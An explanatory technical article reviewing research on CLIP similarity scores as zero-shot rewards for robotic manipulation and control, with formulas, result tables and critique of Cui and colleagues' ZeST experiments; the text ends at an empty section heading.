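# CLIP similarity as a zero-shot reward for robotic manipulation and simple control tasks

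## How an image-text model can stand in for a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a machine, called an agent, learns from experience to maximise a single number, the reward (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*). The agent acts in an environment, receives a reward for each situation it reaches, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase the total. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that produces this number. For robots that is often the hard part, because a programmer must turn "the block is on the other block" into a calculation over positions that a simulator stores but a camera does not provide.

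From 2021 to 2023, several groups tried to avoid this work by using CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They compared the robot's camera view with a sentence or a picture of the finished task and used the score as the reward.

Three studies founded this line of work. In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained simulated agents from written goals, first with unmodified CLIP and then with a retrained version. They first posted the paper in September 2021 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, which appeared in April 2022, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to score recorded frames, mostly of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen,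 against photographs, drawings and text. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in October 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) used unmodified CLIP models and short text prompts to train agents on two textbook control problems and a simulated humanoid.

### Writing the reward by hand

Take a robot arm at a table with two blocks on it. The task is to put the yellow block on the red one. At every timestep the scene is in some state $s$, which includes the position of the arm and of both blocks. The agent chooses an action, the scene moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r$. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Over one attempt, or episode, the rewards add up to the return

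$$g = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy so that the expected return goes up. Nobody shows the agent how to grip a block, and the reward carries all the information it gets about what people want from it.

For this very task Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote a hand-coded reward, which they call the oracle. It gives 1 at each timestep at which the yellow block lies within a set horizontal and a set vertical distance of the red block, and 0 otherwise. With $x$ for horizontal position and $z$ for height, a rule of this kind has the form

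$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x_{\text{yellow}} - x_{\text{red}}| < \varepsilon_1 \text{ and } 0 < z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}} < \varepsilon_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each episode lasts at most 100 timesteps, so an arm that finishes the stack at step 30 and leaves it standing collects about 70 points before discounting.

The rule is short, but it needs the true coordinates of both blocks at every step and two hand-chosen thresholds. A simulator stores the coordinates, but for a real robot, a program would have to work them out from camera images. Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried Mask R-CNN, an object detector, with its standard training on pictures of their block scene. It did not detect the blocks as objects from either a near or a far camera. A detector that did would still need training on the labels "yellow block" and "red block" to tell them apart.

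Besides the difficulty with coordinates, Cui and colleagues point out that detailed scripted rewards take expertise to write and are prone to exploitation, meaning that the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For some tasks, a reward is hard to script even in a simulator with perfect information. The standard simulated humanoid comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of its centre of mass. Rocamonde and colleagues wanted it to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but no ready-made formula existed for those poses.

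### Demonstrations, goal images and sentences

Reward signals typically require access to either the state or a human, according to the slides for Mahmoudieh and colleagues' ICML talk. If the state is unavailable, a person can demonstrate the task for the robot to imitate. For the blocks, this means steering the arm through the whole movement, probably many times, and starting again for each new task. Videos of people doing the task by hand avoid the steering, but someone has to film and curate them. A person can also rate the agent's attempts until a second model learns to predict the ratings, which Rocamonde and colleagues describe as often very expensive.

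A goal image requires less, only one picture of the yellow block sitting on the red one. But Cui and colleagues object that somebody must stack the blocks to take the picture, and a robot is not much use if a human has to finish its job first. The picture also includes details that are not part of the goal, such as where on the table the stack stands, how the light falls and where the arm has come to rest. Mahmoudieh and colleagues give the example of a robot that should go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant. If the goal image shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may avoid a blue chair beside a red flower, although that would also meet the goal. A set of images that covers the variation would solve this, but it takes more work to collect. Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, add that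 a goal image contains too little information for tasks that do not consist in reaching some end state.

Cui and colleagues proposed taking the goal image from elsewhere, such as a photograph of an open microwave from the internet or a hand-drawn sketch, so that nobody has to perform the task first. But the model comparing the images must then recognise that the microwave in the photograph and the robot's microwave are in the same state.

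A sentence is the easiest kind of goal for a user to give, but it requires the most interpretation by the machine. "Open the microwave" is useful only to a system that can find a microwave in an image and tell an open one from a closed one. Sentences also leave out details, a problem that Rocamonde and colleagues expect to grow with the complexity of the task. Systems that accepted language goals existed before 2021, but according to Mahmoudieh and colleagues, they still took their training reward from the simulator's true state or from demonstrations. Stating the goal was easy, but checking whether the robot had reached it took as much work as before, and CLIP looked like a way to do that checking.

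### What CLIP computes

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Both embeddings are vectors in one shared space, so one can measure the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

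which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is simply their dot product $u \cdot v$.

The training makes the angles meaningful. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, describes the exercise: given an image, predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts accompanied it in the dataset. The dataset held 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For pair number $k$ in a batch, with image embedding $i_k$ and text embedding $t_k$, the quantity that training drives down is, in the form in which Cui and colleagues write it,

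$$\mathcal{L}_k = -\log \frac{e^{\,i_k \cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\,i_k \cdot t_n/\tau}} \; - \; \log \frac{e^{\,i_k \cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_n e^{\,i_n \cdot t_k/\tau}} .$$

The first term is small when the image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The second is small when the caption scores higher with its own image than with the other images. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss. Researchers call this contrastive training because it compares each correct pair with incorrect pairs from the same batch. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it. CLIP's training therefore does not determine what score a good match should have.

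CLIP recognises common objects well, but OpenAI found it only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging how close the nearest car in a photo is. Its weakness at judging distance is a reason to worry that it may not reliably distinguish a yellow block on a red block from one beside it. Its answers can also shift with the wording of the text.

### The similarity reward and the training loop

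Write $\psi(s)$ for the camera picture of state $s$, $E_I$ for the image encoder and $E_L$ for the text encoder. For a goal in words, $l$, the raw similarity reward is

$$R_{\text{text}}(s) = \cos\big(E_L(l),\, E_I(\psi(s))\big),$$

and for a goal image $G$ it is

$$R_{\text{image}}(s) = \cos\big(E_I(G),\, E_I(\psi(s))\big).$$

The image version never uses the text encoder, so it works with any image model that produces embeddings. Rocamonde and colleagues used the text version. Mahmoudieh and colleagues used the plain dot product, with "an image of a yellow block on top of a red block" as the text for the stacking task. Cui and colleagues defined the reward for both text and image goals. They also defined a variant called delta similarity, which compares changes since the start instead of single frames.

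Inside a training run the similarity simply takes the place of the number that the simulator would have supplied. The procedure of Rocamonde and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The text encoder embeds the goal sentence. This happens once, before training starts.
2. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program stores each step (state, action, next state) without a reward.
3. When enough steps have piled up, the program renders a picture for each of them and the image encoder embeds the pictures.
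4. The cosine between each picture's embedding and the goal embedding becomes the reward for that step.
5. A standard learning algorithm updates the policy on the steps that now have rewards, and the cycle returns to step 2.

For the humanoid, CLIP processed images in batches of 3,200, and four GPUs shared the rendering and encoding. The learning algorithm is unchanged. The humanoid was trained with online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own new attempts. Cui and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which CLIP only scores attempts that have already been recorded.

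### Why the order of the scores matters more than their size

In a hypothetical example, CLIP gives 0.24 to a frame with both blocks on the table, 0.26 to one with the yellow block held above the red, and 0.28 to the finished stack. It doesn't matter that these scores are far below 1, because in episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. The agent gets the most reward by stacking the blocks, and the reward rises slightly at each stage along the way, which helps it learn. But if the held block scored 0.29, the best policy would be to hold it above the red block until the episode ended.

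Mahmoudieh and colleagues saw much the same pattern in real scores. They plotted CLIP's dot product over a series of frames in which a blue object moved toward a yellow one, where the goal was to bring them close together. The score rose as the objects approached each other but dipped at the closest frame, so an agent would have scored highest by stopping short. When the goal was an upright pendulum, the score rose as the pendulum neared vertical from either side.

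Rocamonde and colleagues put the point into a formula for tasks in which each state either is a goal state or is not. The correlation between the CLIP reward and the true 0-or-1 reward is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}} \left( \bar{R}_{\text{goal}} - \bar{R}_{\text{other}} \right),$$

where the bars mark the average CLIP reward over goal states and over all other states, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The absolute level cancels out, and what remains is the gap between the two groups relative to the spread of the scores. They conclude that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward depends entirely on this correlation. That seems too strong. An agent looks for the highest score it can reach, not for a good average, and one rare wrong state that outscores the goal can spoil the result while $\rho$ stays comfortably positive.

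The absolute level of the reward matters when an episode can end early. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced, the usual version stops as soon as the pole falls. Any positive reward will then teach the agent to balance the pole, even if the reward ignores the image, because a longer episode earns more total reward. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early stop for this reason. Other results with CLIP rewards may have the same problem if their episodes can end early.

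### What "zero-shot" covers

The term "zero-shot" comes from classification, where CLIP sorts a benchmark's pictures into categories without training on that benchmark's examples. Applied to rewards, it describes only the reward function, which uses CLIP without training it on pictures of the task. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume no human annotations and no examples that pair the agent's earlier experience with goals. Rocamonde and colleagues use "learning-free" as a synonym.

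The agent still needs full training. Rocamonde and colleagues trained for 3 million steps on each control problem and 10 million on each humanoid task. At 100 steps per episode, the agent made 100,000 attempts at a humanoid task such as kneeling. Researchers also still choose the prompt, the camera position and the look of the scene, and may do so with CLIP's weaknesses in mind.

"Zero-shot" also does not guarantee that CLIP's training data contained nothing similar to the task. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how CLIP filters training data, notes, so outsiders cannot search them for robot arms or screenshots of well-known simulators. Such a search is possible for later open versions of CLIP trained on public data, including three of the four sizes that Rocamonde and colleagues compared.

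Mahmoudieh and colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly. Their base reward uses CLIP unchanged, but their main reward, which is spatially grounded, uses a CLIP model that they retrained on images of the robot's own scene, with program-written captions describing where the objects were. This required no human labelling, but the method needs the names of the objects in advance. Because the model was retrained on the same scene in which it is used to compute rewards, their successes with it don't show that CLIP can serve as a reward without further training. They also apply "zero-shot" to their final policy, which carries out written goals about a block colour absent from its training.

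## Ranking recorded frames by their similarity to a goal

Researchers can check whether a similarity score could serve as a reward by computing it on recordings in which they already know which frames show the goal. If the goal is an open microwave and the frames that show one score highest, the score can at least identify the goal. The test doesn't require training an agent, so researchers can compare many encoders, goals and formulas with little compute.

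Cui and colleagues ran a large set of such tests in 2022. Their framework, ZeST (zero-shot task specification), has three interchangeable parts: an encoder, a choice of what to compare (the embeddings or the changes in them), and a measure of closeness (cosine similarity or L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors). Besides CLIP, they tried two encoders trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet50 was trained with the labels and MoCo without them. Neither can process text, so only CLIP could take a goal in words.

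### The kitchen recordings

Most of the tests used Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where a robot arm can turn burner knobs and open a microwave, hinged doors and a sliding door. Cui and colleagues added random noise of varying strength to the actions of policies that already performed these tasks well, so some attempts succeeded and others failed. The paper's text lists five tasks but its results cover six, apparently because they count the left and right hinged doors separately.

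The goal was a picture of the finished task in the simulated kitchen (a same-scene image), a photograph from the internet, a drawing or a written instruction.

### Comparing frames and comparing changes

Let $X_t$ be the camera frame at time $t$, $X_0$ the first frame of the attempt, and $E_I$ the image encoder. Raw similarity, $\phi_{\text{raw}} = \cos(E_I(X_t), E_I(G_f))$, compares the frame directly with a picture $G_f$ of the finished task. For delta similarity the user also supplies a picture $G_0$ of the situation before the task, and the score is

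$$\phi_{\text{delta}} = \cos\big(E_I(X_t) - E_I(X_0),\;\; E_I(G_f) - E_I(G_0)\big).$$

Delta similarity ranks frames by how closely their change from the start of the attempt matches the change from the "before" picture to the "after" picture.

An invented example with three-number embeddings shows the difference. Suppose the first number stands for "this is a kitchen", the second for how far the microwave door is open, and the third for the brightness of the room. The attempt starts at $(10, 0, 0)$. The correct later frame, $(10, 1, 0)$, shows the door open. Another later frame, $(10, 0, 1)$, shows the door closed and the room slightly brighter. The user's two photographs come from a bright kitchen, with embeddings $(9, 0, 3)$ before the door is opened and $(9, 1, 3)$ after.

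Raw similarity gives

$$\text{correct: } \frac{91}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{91}} \approx 0.949, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{93}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{91}} \approx 0.970,$$

so the wrong frame wins. Its extra brightness makes it more like the photograph than the open door does. For delta similarity, the change between the two photographs is $(0, 1, 0)$. The correct frame has changed by $(0, 1, 0)$ since the start and scores 1. The wrong frame has changed by $(0, 0, 1)$ and scores 0. Subtraction has removed the brightness that both photographs share.

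This works in the example because opening the door adds the same vector to the embedding in both kitchens, which CLIP's training does not guarantee. The two photographs should also differ in little besides the door, because if they show different microwaves, the goal vector will also include the difference between the microwaves.

Delta similarity with a cosine also has the drawback, as a reward, of ignoring the size of a change. A frame with the door a tenth of the way open, $(10, 0.1, 0)$, scores 1, the same as a frame with the door fully open. When little has changed, the score depends on the direction of a very small difference, and it is undefined for the start frame.

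A later variant doesn't have this problem. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the delta idea to text, with the opposite instruction as the "before" text, so that "open microwave" is paired with "close microwave". It used the plain dot product. With $E_L$ for the text encoder, $l$ for the instruction and $l_0$ for its opposite, the product expands to

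$$\big(E_I(X_t) - E_I(X_0)\big) \cdot \big(E_L(l) - E_L(l_0)\big) = E_I(X_t)\cdot E_L(l) \;-\; E_I(X_t)\cdot E_L(l_0) \;-\; c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every frame of an attempt. A frame therefore scores high if it matches "open microwave" better than it matches "close microwave". The start frame only shifts all scores by a constant. In the numerical example, a dot product would give 0.1 to the slightly open door and 1 to the fully open one.

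Cui and colleagues checked whether CLIP's delta scores on the microwave task simply measure how much the picture has changed. They found that large pixel differences did not correspond to high scores.

### Measuring success

The main measure is the top-25 success rate. The program scores every frame in the dataset, takes the 25 with the highest scores, and counts how many of them really show the goal achieved:

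$$\text{Top-25} = \frac{1}{25} \sum_{X_i \in T_{25}} I(X_i),$$

where $T_{25}$ is the set of the 25 best-scored frames and $I(X_i)$ is 1 for a goal frame and 0 for any other. The dataset must contain at least 25 goal frames, or a perfect ranking could not reach 100%. Frames picked at random would succeed as often as goal frames occur in the data. That is 8.0% of the time for the microwave, 33.4% for the sliding door and 11.4% on average over the six tasks.

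This measure ignores how the score behaves on all the other frames. Cui and colleagues therefore added a second one, dataset total variation, which covers the whole dataset $D$:

$$\text{DTV} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X_i \in D} \left| \frac{I(X_i)}{\mu} - \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j} \right| .$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of goal frames and $\phi_i$ is the score of frame $i$. The first fraction divides a total weight of 1 evenly among the goal frames and gives the other frames 0. The second is the weight that the scores give each frame. Lower values are better. CLIP had the lowest total variation of the three encoders for every kind of image goal.

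Cui and colleagues used total variation to choose their formula. Delta similarity scored best with cosine for image goals and with L2 distance for text goals. They made this choice on the same kitchen recordings they used to measure success rates, so the labels of the correct frames somewhat influenced the method. The advantage was probably small, since there were only four combinations to choose from.

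They also recommend using more than one goal picture. Each task had 50 goal samples. To combine them, the program pairs each "after" picture with the "before" picture most similar to it, computes the delta similarity for each pair and averages the results. More samples generally improved the ranking, though the number needed for a given success rate varied by task. Using several goal pictures is less convenient for a user than sending the robot one photograph from the internet.

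### Results for the kitchen tasks

In a narrow dataset (ND), all recordings concern one task, such as attempts to open the microwave. The diverse dataset (DD) mixes the recordings of all tasks, so a good score depends on identifying the right object as well as the right state. The appendix labels the results below SGSD and SGDD without defining these codes. "DD" evidently means the diverse dataset, and "SD" appears to mean the narrow one.

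| Goal | CLIP, narrow | MoCo, narrow | ResNet50, narrow | CLIP, diverse | MoCo, diverse | ResNet50, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-scene images | 90.8% | 86.8% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Internet images | 60.7% | 43.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Drawings | 41.9% | 29.3% | 24.8% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| Text | 9.8% | – | – | 0.0% | – | – |

When the goal images came from the robot's own scene, CLIP found the right frames almost every time in the narrow test, where chance is 11.4%, but its lead over the other encoders was small. The lead grew with internet images, and in the diverse dataset CLIP was the only encoder to have any real success with them. This is the paper's best evidence that CLIP can connect a photograph of one microwave with the state of another.

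Cui and colleagues' paper and project page both report a 14-fold improvement over random guessing, but neither the paper's introduction nor the project page names the setting. The results section gives the figure as "near 14-fold" for CLIP on the diverse dataset, with internet images as goals. CLIP's success rate there was 37.0%, which implies a chance rate of about 2.6%. That is plausible, since mixing in other tasks makes the goal frames of any one task rarer. In the narrow test with the same kind of goal, CLIP's success rate was much higher, but the chance rate was higher by a larger factor, so CLIP did only about five times better than chance. On the diverse dataset, an agent that took one of CLIP's top 25 frames as its goal would still get a wrong one nearly two times in three.

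CLIP did far worse in two further sets of results, coded DGSD and DGDD. With same-scene images, it reached 17.5% in DGSD, behind both ResNet50 (32.4%) and MoCo (27.4%). In DGDD, which Cui and colleagues call the hardest setting, CLIP reached 15.1% and the other two 0%. The 90.8% therefore comes from a favourable version of the test, but the paper doesn't define "DG", so readers cannot tell what made these other versions so much harder.

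CLIP did better on action selection, a looser task in which the goal is a kind of change, such as opening, and any object that undergoes an equivalent change counts. Someone who wants the microwave opened could therefore use pictures of a cabinet door. On the mixed kitchen data, CLIP scored 94.0% with same-scene images, 63.9% with internet images, 51.7% with drawings and 18.0% with text. MoCo nearly matched it with same-scene images (92.7%) and internet images (61.1%).

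### Goals in pictures and goals in words

Text goals were by far the least useful. In the narrow test they did slightly worse than random choice, and in the diverse dataset none of the top 25 frames was correct for any of the six tasks. This is surprising because CLIP is trained to match images with text, never with other images, yet it compared images well in the kitchen.

Cui and colleagues did not test why text failed, and their text and image goals differed in several ways. Comparing a frame with a text goal involves two encoders, while comparing it with an image goal involves only one. Their texts were instructions, whereas most captions on the internet describe what is already in the picture. L2 distance had worked better than cosine similarity for text, but the text row in the table of success rates is not labeled with the measure used. The result is evidence only against these instructions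 in this scene. Different wording might have done better, though probably not well enough to match photographs.

More recent work suggests that text can do better than chance at a different ranking task. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) used CLIP with descriptions of the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", rather than commands. They subtracted a penalty for similarity to the first frame, which serves much the same purpose as delta similarity. To test the score, they took frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from successful attempts at five simulated robot tasks and checked whether it rose from each frame to the next. It rose in 72% of the steps, compared with about half expected from random scores.

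The best alternative, in which another model first describes each frame in words, reached 67% and took about two seconds per frame, compared with about five milliseconds for CLIP. The difference in speed is more convincing than the difference in accuracy, which may come from a single step. Zhang and colleagues report another result as a count over six episodes, and if those are the whole benchmark, four frames per episode give at most 18 steps between consecutive frames. The test also differs from the kitchen one because every frame comes from a successful attempt, so the score has to put the stages of that attempt in order but never has to tell a success from a near miss.

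### Large differences between tasks

The averages for the kitchen hide very uneven results. These are CLIP's success rates for each task in the narrow datasets, with the knobs numbered as in the paper:

| Task | Chance | Same-scene images | Internet images | Drawings | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knob 2 | 4.9% | 100.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Knob 3 | 10.9% | 98.0% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
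| Left hinged door | 5.7% | 91.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Right hinged door | 5.3% | 100.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Sliding door | 33.4% | 62.0% | 80.3% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| Microwave | 8.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 57.0% | 1.0% |

With internet images as goals, CLIP recognised opened doors and microwaves but mostly failed on turned knobs. Cui and colleagues write that their approach is limited to tasks with a salient visual change other than one of position or location, and turning a knob changes few pixels. But with goal images from the same scene, CLIP identified the turned knobs almost perfectly, so its embedding must capture the change. The difficulty seems to be matching the knob to one on a different stove.

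Other differences are harder to explain. Drawings gave 98% for the left hinged door and 0% for the right one. With text, most of the average comes from the right hinged door, and the other five tasks average 2.6%. For the sliding door, a third of all frames show the goal, so a text score of 4% means that CLIP systematically ranked the wrong frames higher. An agent rewarded for CLIP similarity would therefore have an incentive not to move the door.

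Single numbers like these deserve little weight because the 25 best frames are not independent tests. Neighbouring frames of a recording look almost alike and get almost the same score, so all 25 may come from one or two attempts. The diverse kitchen results are consistent with this, since 20 of CLIP's 24 success rates there (six tasks with four kinds of goal) are exactly 0% or 100%. The 16.7% average for drawings comes from one task that succeeded completely and five that failed completely. With results like these, a change in one task can shift a six-task average by about 17 percentage points.

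### Videos of people opening things

Cui and colleagues repeated the ranking test on Something-Something V2, a dataset of short clips of people performing everyday actions, filmed with hand-held cameras. They chose clips of people opening doors, drawers, boxes, fridges, laptops, washing machines and ovens. In the version that uses only real images, frames from one clip specify the goal and the program ranks other frames. They ran each test ten times, with a different goal clip each time.

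Here the order of the encoders reversed. In the SGSD results, CLIP reached 47.1%, ResNet50 89.7% and MoCo 89.6%. CLIP came last on all seven objects. On laptops it scored 23%, while the others scored 97% and 95%. It came close to them only on boxes, where it scored 61% and they scored 68% and 66%. In the mixed version (SGDD), CLIP fell to 6.0%, ResNet50 to 49.1% and MoCo to 54.7%.

Cui and colleagues describe CLIP's 47.1% on these videos as only marginally better than random guessing, even though it compares well with the kitchen results. Random guessing must have scored far higher here than in the kitchen, presumably because the object is already open in a large share of the frames. The paper's published abstract calls the pre-trained models "surprisingly effective" in simulated tasks and on real-world data, but on the real videos that description fits ResNet50 and MoCo much better than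 CLIP.

When rendered pictures of 3D objects specified the goal instead, ResNet50 dropped to 52.0% and MoCo to 63.9%, while CLIP stayed about the same, at 48.9%. CLIP's stability is not much of a merit, since its score was already close to chance. In action selection with real images, the gap between the encoders nearly closed, with 74% for CLIP and 79% for ResNet50. CLIP's deficit on human videos therefore depends a good deal on what the test counts as a match.

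Cui and colleagues suggest that CLIP did well in the kitchen because it was trained on 400 million images, compared with 15 million for the ImageNet encoders. They did not test this hypothesis, for instance by training one kind of encoder on datasets of different sizes. The same three encoders, with the same training data, ranked in the opposite order on the human videos, which is evidence against the hypothesis in its simplest form.

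For the videos, Cui and colleagues cite the unsteady camera and hands covering the object as difficulties. These affected all three encoders, so they don't explain by themselves why CLIP suffered most. Cui and colleagues also suggest that later work try encoders trained on large collections of video, which they expect to do better. Their experiments don't establish why CLIP won in one setting and lost in the other, so a user with a new scene could not have predicted from them which encoder to choose.

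### Frames that the recordings do not contain

The ranking test closely resembles one practical use of the score, in which a robot searches its past recordings for the frame that best matches the user's goal and passes it to a policy that can already reach a given image. Here the score is only used to choose among existing frames, and the top-25 success rate measures how often that choice is good.

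A reward has a harder job, because the highest score an agent can reach may lie outside the recordings:

$$\max_{s \,\in\, \text{reachable}} R(s) \;\geq\; \max_{s \,\in\, \text{recorded}} R(s).$$

The recorded frames in the kitchen come from expert policies with added noise, none of which was optimized to raise a CLIP score. The arm might be able to take a pose in front of the camera that CLIP scores as similar to an open microwave. If no recorded attempt includes that pose, the ranking can still be perfect, but an agent in training may find the pose and stay there. Cui and colleagues also used their scores to train policies, but mainly from recorded attempts, which limits this danger.

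A good top-25 result also doesn't guarantee that the score will guide an agent toward the goal. A score that is high on every goal frame and random on all others would reach 100%, but it would give an untrained agent no hint about which way to move. Cui and colleagues found a related weakness when they scored simulated attempts at assembling a table in several steps. The average similarity was higher for later subgoals than for earlier ones, but the scores did not show when the robot had completed each step.

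Some learned reward models have failed in states that their test data didn't cover. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied reward models trained on preferences between attempts. Some reached 99.5% accuracy on test data, yet agents trained on them still behaved badly. The agents had moved into situations unlike those in the data, where the model wrongly gave high rewards. CLIP learns its scores differently, but a ranking test on recorded frames, like a test set of recorded attempts, can't show how a reward scores states that weren't recorded.

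*VIP* (2022) provides a closer parallel, in Franka Kitchen itself. It introduced an encoder trained on videos of people and used the distance between the embeddings of the current frame and a same-scene goal image as a live reward. A search program tried many action sequences in the simulator and favoured those with the highest reward. As it tried more sequences per step, average success with the new encoder rose to as much as 44%. With the two strongest alternatives, ResNet50 and another encoder trained on human videos, more search often made the robot do worse. *VIP* attributes this to rewards with many local optima unrelated to progress on the task, which a stronger search exploits more easily. ResNet50 had reached 77.7% with same-scene goals in the narrow ranking test of Cui and colleagues, although they had scored it with delta similarity. The experiment with more search did not include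 CLIP, which was not among the strongest alternatives.

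## Learning manipulation from recorded attempts scored by similarity

Researchers can use similarity scores to train a policy without any new attempts by the robot. They score every frame of the recorded attempts against the goal, use the score as that frame's reward, and train the policy on the labelled recordings with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Cui and colleagues tried this in Franka Kitchen with photographs from the internet as goals. Their policy did better than the average attempt it had learned from, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the scores.

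### Two ways of copying

The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning. A network receives the frame $X_t$ and learns to predict the action $a_t$ that the recorded policy took there, by minimising

$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi(X_t),\, a_t\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the network's policy and $\ell$ measures how far its prediction is from the recorded action. Rewards play no part in this. Behaviour cloning copies failed attempts as readily as successful ones, so it tends to do about as well as the average recording.

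The Decision Transformer also copies recorded actions, but it has an additional input, the return-to-go

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t' \geq t} r_{t'} ,$$

which is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ to the end of the attempt. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the return-to-go and the preceding states and actions. After training, the user asks for a high return and the network produces the actions that went with high returns in the data.

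Suppose a frame with the microwave closed scores 0.2 and a frame with it open scores 0.8. In one recorded attempt of 100 steps, the arm reaches for the handle and opens the door, which is open for the last 60 steps. The return is $40 \times 0.2 + 60 \times 0.8 = 56$. In another attempt of the same length, the arm drifts away and the door stays closed, so the return is $100 \times 0.2 = 20$. Both attempts start from the same frame, so behaviour cloning has two conflicting actions to copy. The Decision Transformer learns to associate a return-to-go of 56 with reaching and 20 with drifting, so it reaches when the user asks for 56. If CLIP had scored the failed attempt higher, asking for a high return would have made the arm drift away.

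The program must also use the scores while the robot carries out the task. After each step, it subtracts the reward just received from the target return and gives the network the remainder, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

### The result in the kitchen

Cui and colleagues report returns as a percentage of an expert policy's return, averaged over the tasks. The recorded attempts averaged 81.19%. Behaviour cloning reached 80.67%, almost the same as its training data, while the Decision Transformer trained on similarity scores reached 90.77%, closing about half of the gap between the recordings and the expert. These percentages are not success rates. Elsewhere the paper mentions a dense ground-truth reward, which would give credit for partial progress, so a policy can probably earn much of the return without finishing the task.

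The 90.77% is the result "when goal images with high similarity are selected", but Cui and colleagues don't say what the images had to be similar to, how many they left out, or how the policy did without the selection. They may have used a procedure suggested in the appendix, which filters goal images by how closely their embeddings match the robot's own observations, to reduce differences in viewpoint. A robot could do this automatically and without labels. If they instead tried several sets of images and kept the one that gave the best policy, the figure would be too optimistic. Either way, a user who supplies a single photograph may get a worse result.

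It is also unclear which encoder produced the scores. The experiment's description mentions only ZeST similarity, which could mean CLIP, ResNet50 or MoCo, and Cui and colleagues' project page repeats the claim without naming one. CLIP is the most likely choice because it had done best at ranking kitchen frames against internet images, but citing 90.77% as a CLIP result is still partly a guess. The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs or include error bars for this comparison.

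### The missing controls

Cui and colleagues argue that if the Decision Transformer improves on behaviour cloning, the similarity scores are a reasonable substitute for a reward. They call the use of rewards the "major difference" between the two methods. But the Decision Transformer also uses a history of earlier frames and actions, which can help it choose better actions whatever the rewards are, so the improvement might not come from the scores.

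Two more training runs would have helped to separate these effects. A Decision Transformer trained on the hand-coded reward would show how much performance is lost by using similarity scores instead. One trained on a meaningless reward, such as zero everywhere, would show how much the method gains without any information about the goal. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), which tested learned rewards on four manipulation tasks, had already included both kinds of control by training its offline algorithm on the true reward and on a flat one.

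The meaningless reward is the more important control here, because offline algorithms can do surprisingly well with one. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five algorithms, including the Decision Transformer, on recordings whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. Their data for 15 simulated manipulation tasks resembled the kitchen data, with 10 attempts per task by a scripted expert and 100 by the same expert with noise added to its actions. The Decision Transformer did about equally well with every reward. They suggest this may be because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

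A Decision Transformer can beat behaviour cloning even without a useful reward. When trained on one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, Li and colleagues' behaviour-cloning policy kept the robot upright for 345 steps on average. The Decision Transformer kept it upright for 934 steps with the true reward and 742 with every reward set to zero, so it retained about two thirds of its advantage over behaviour cloning. The comparison isn't perfect, because Li and colleagues had removed from the zero-reward data the steps in which the robot falls.

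Some evidence also comes from Franka Kitchen, though with different recordings and a different algorithm. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced the rewards in three standard kitchen datasets. The algorithm scored 0.3 on all three with either the true reward or zeros, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 with a constant equal to the average reward. Shin and colleagues write that trivial rewards significantly degrade performance in the kitchen, but these scores are weak support for that because they are rounded to one decimal and averaged over three runs.

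The similarity scores may well have helped in Cui and colleagues' experiment, but the three numbers don't establish this, because a Decision Transformer that would have reached about 90% with any reward could have produced the same results.

### Why fixed recordings are a mild test

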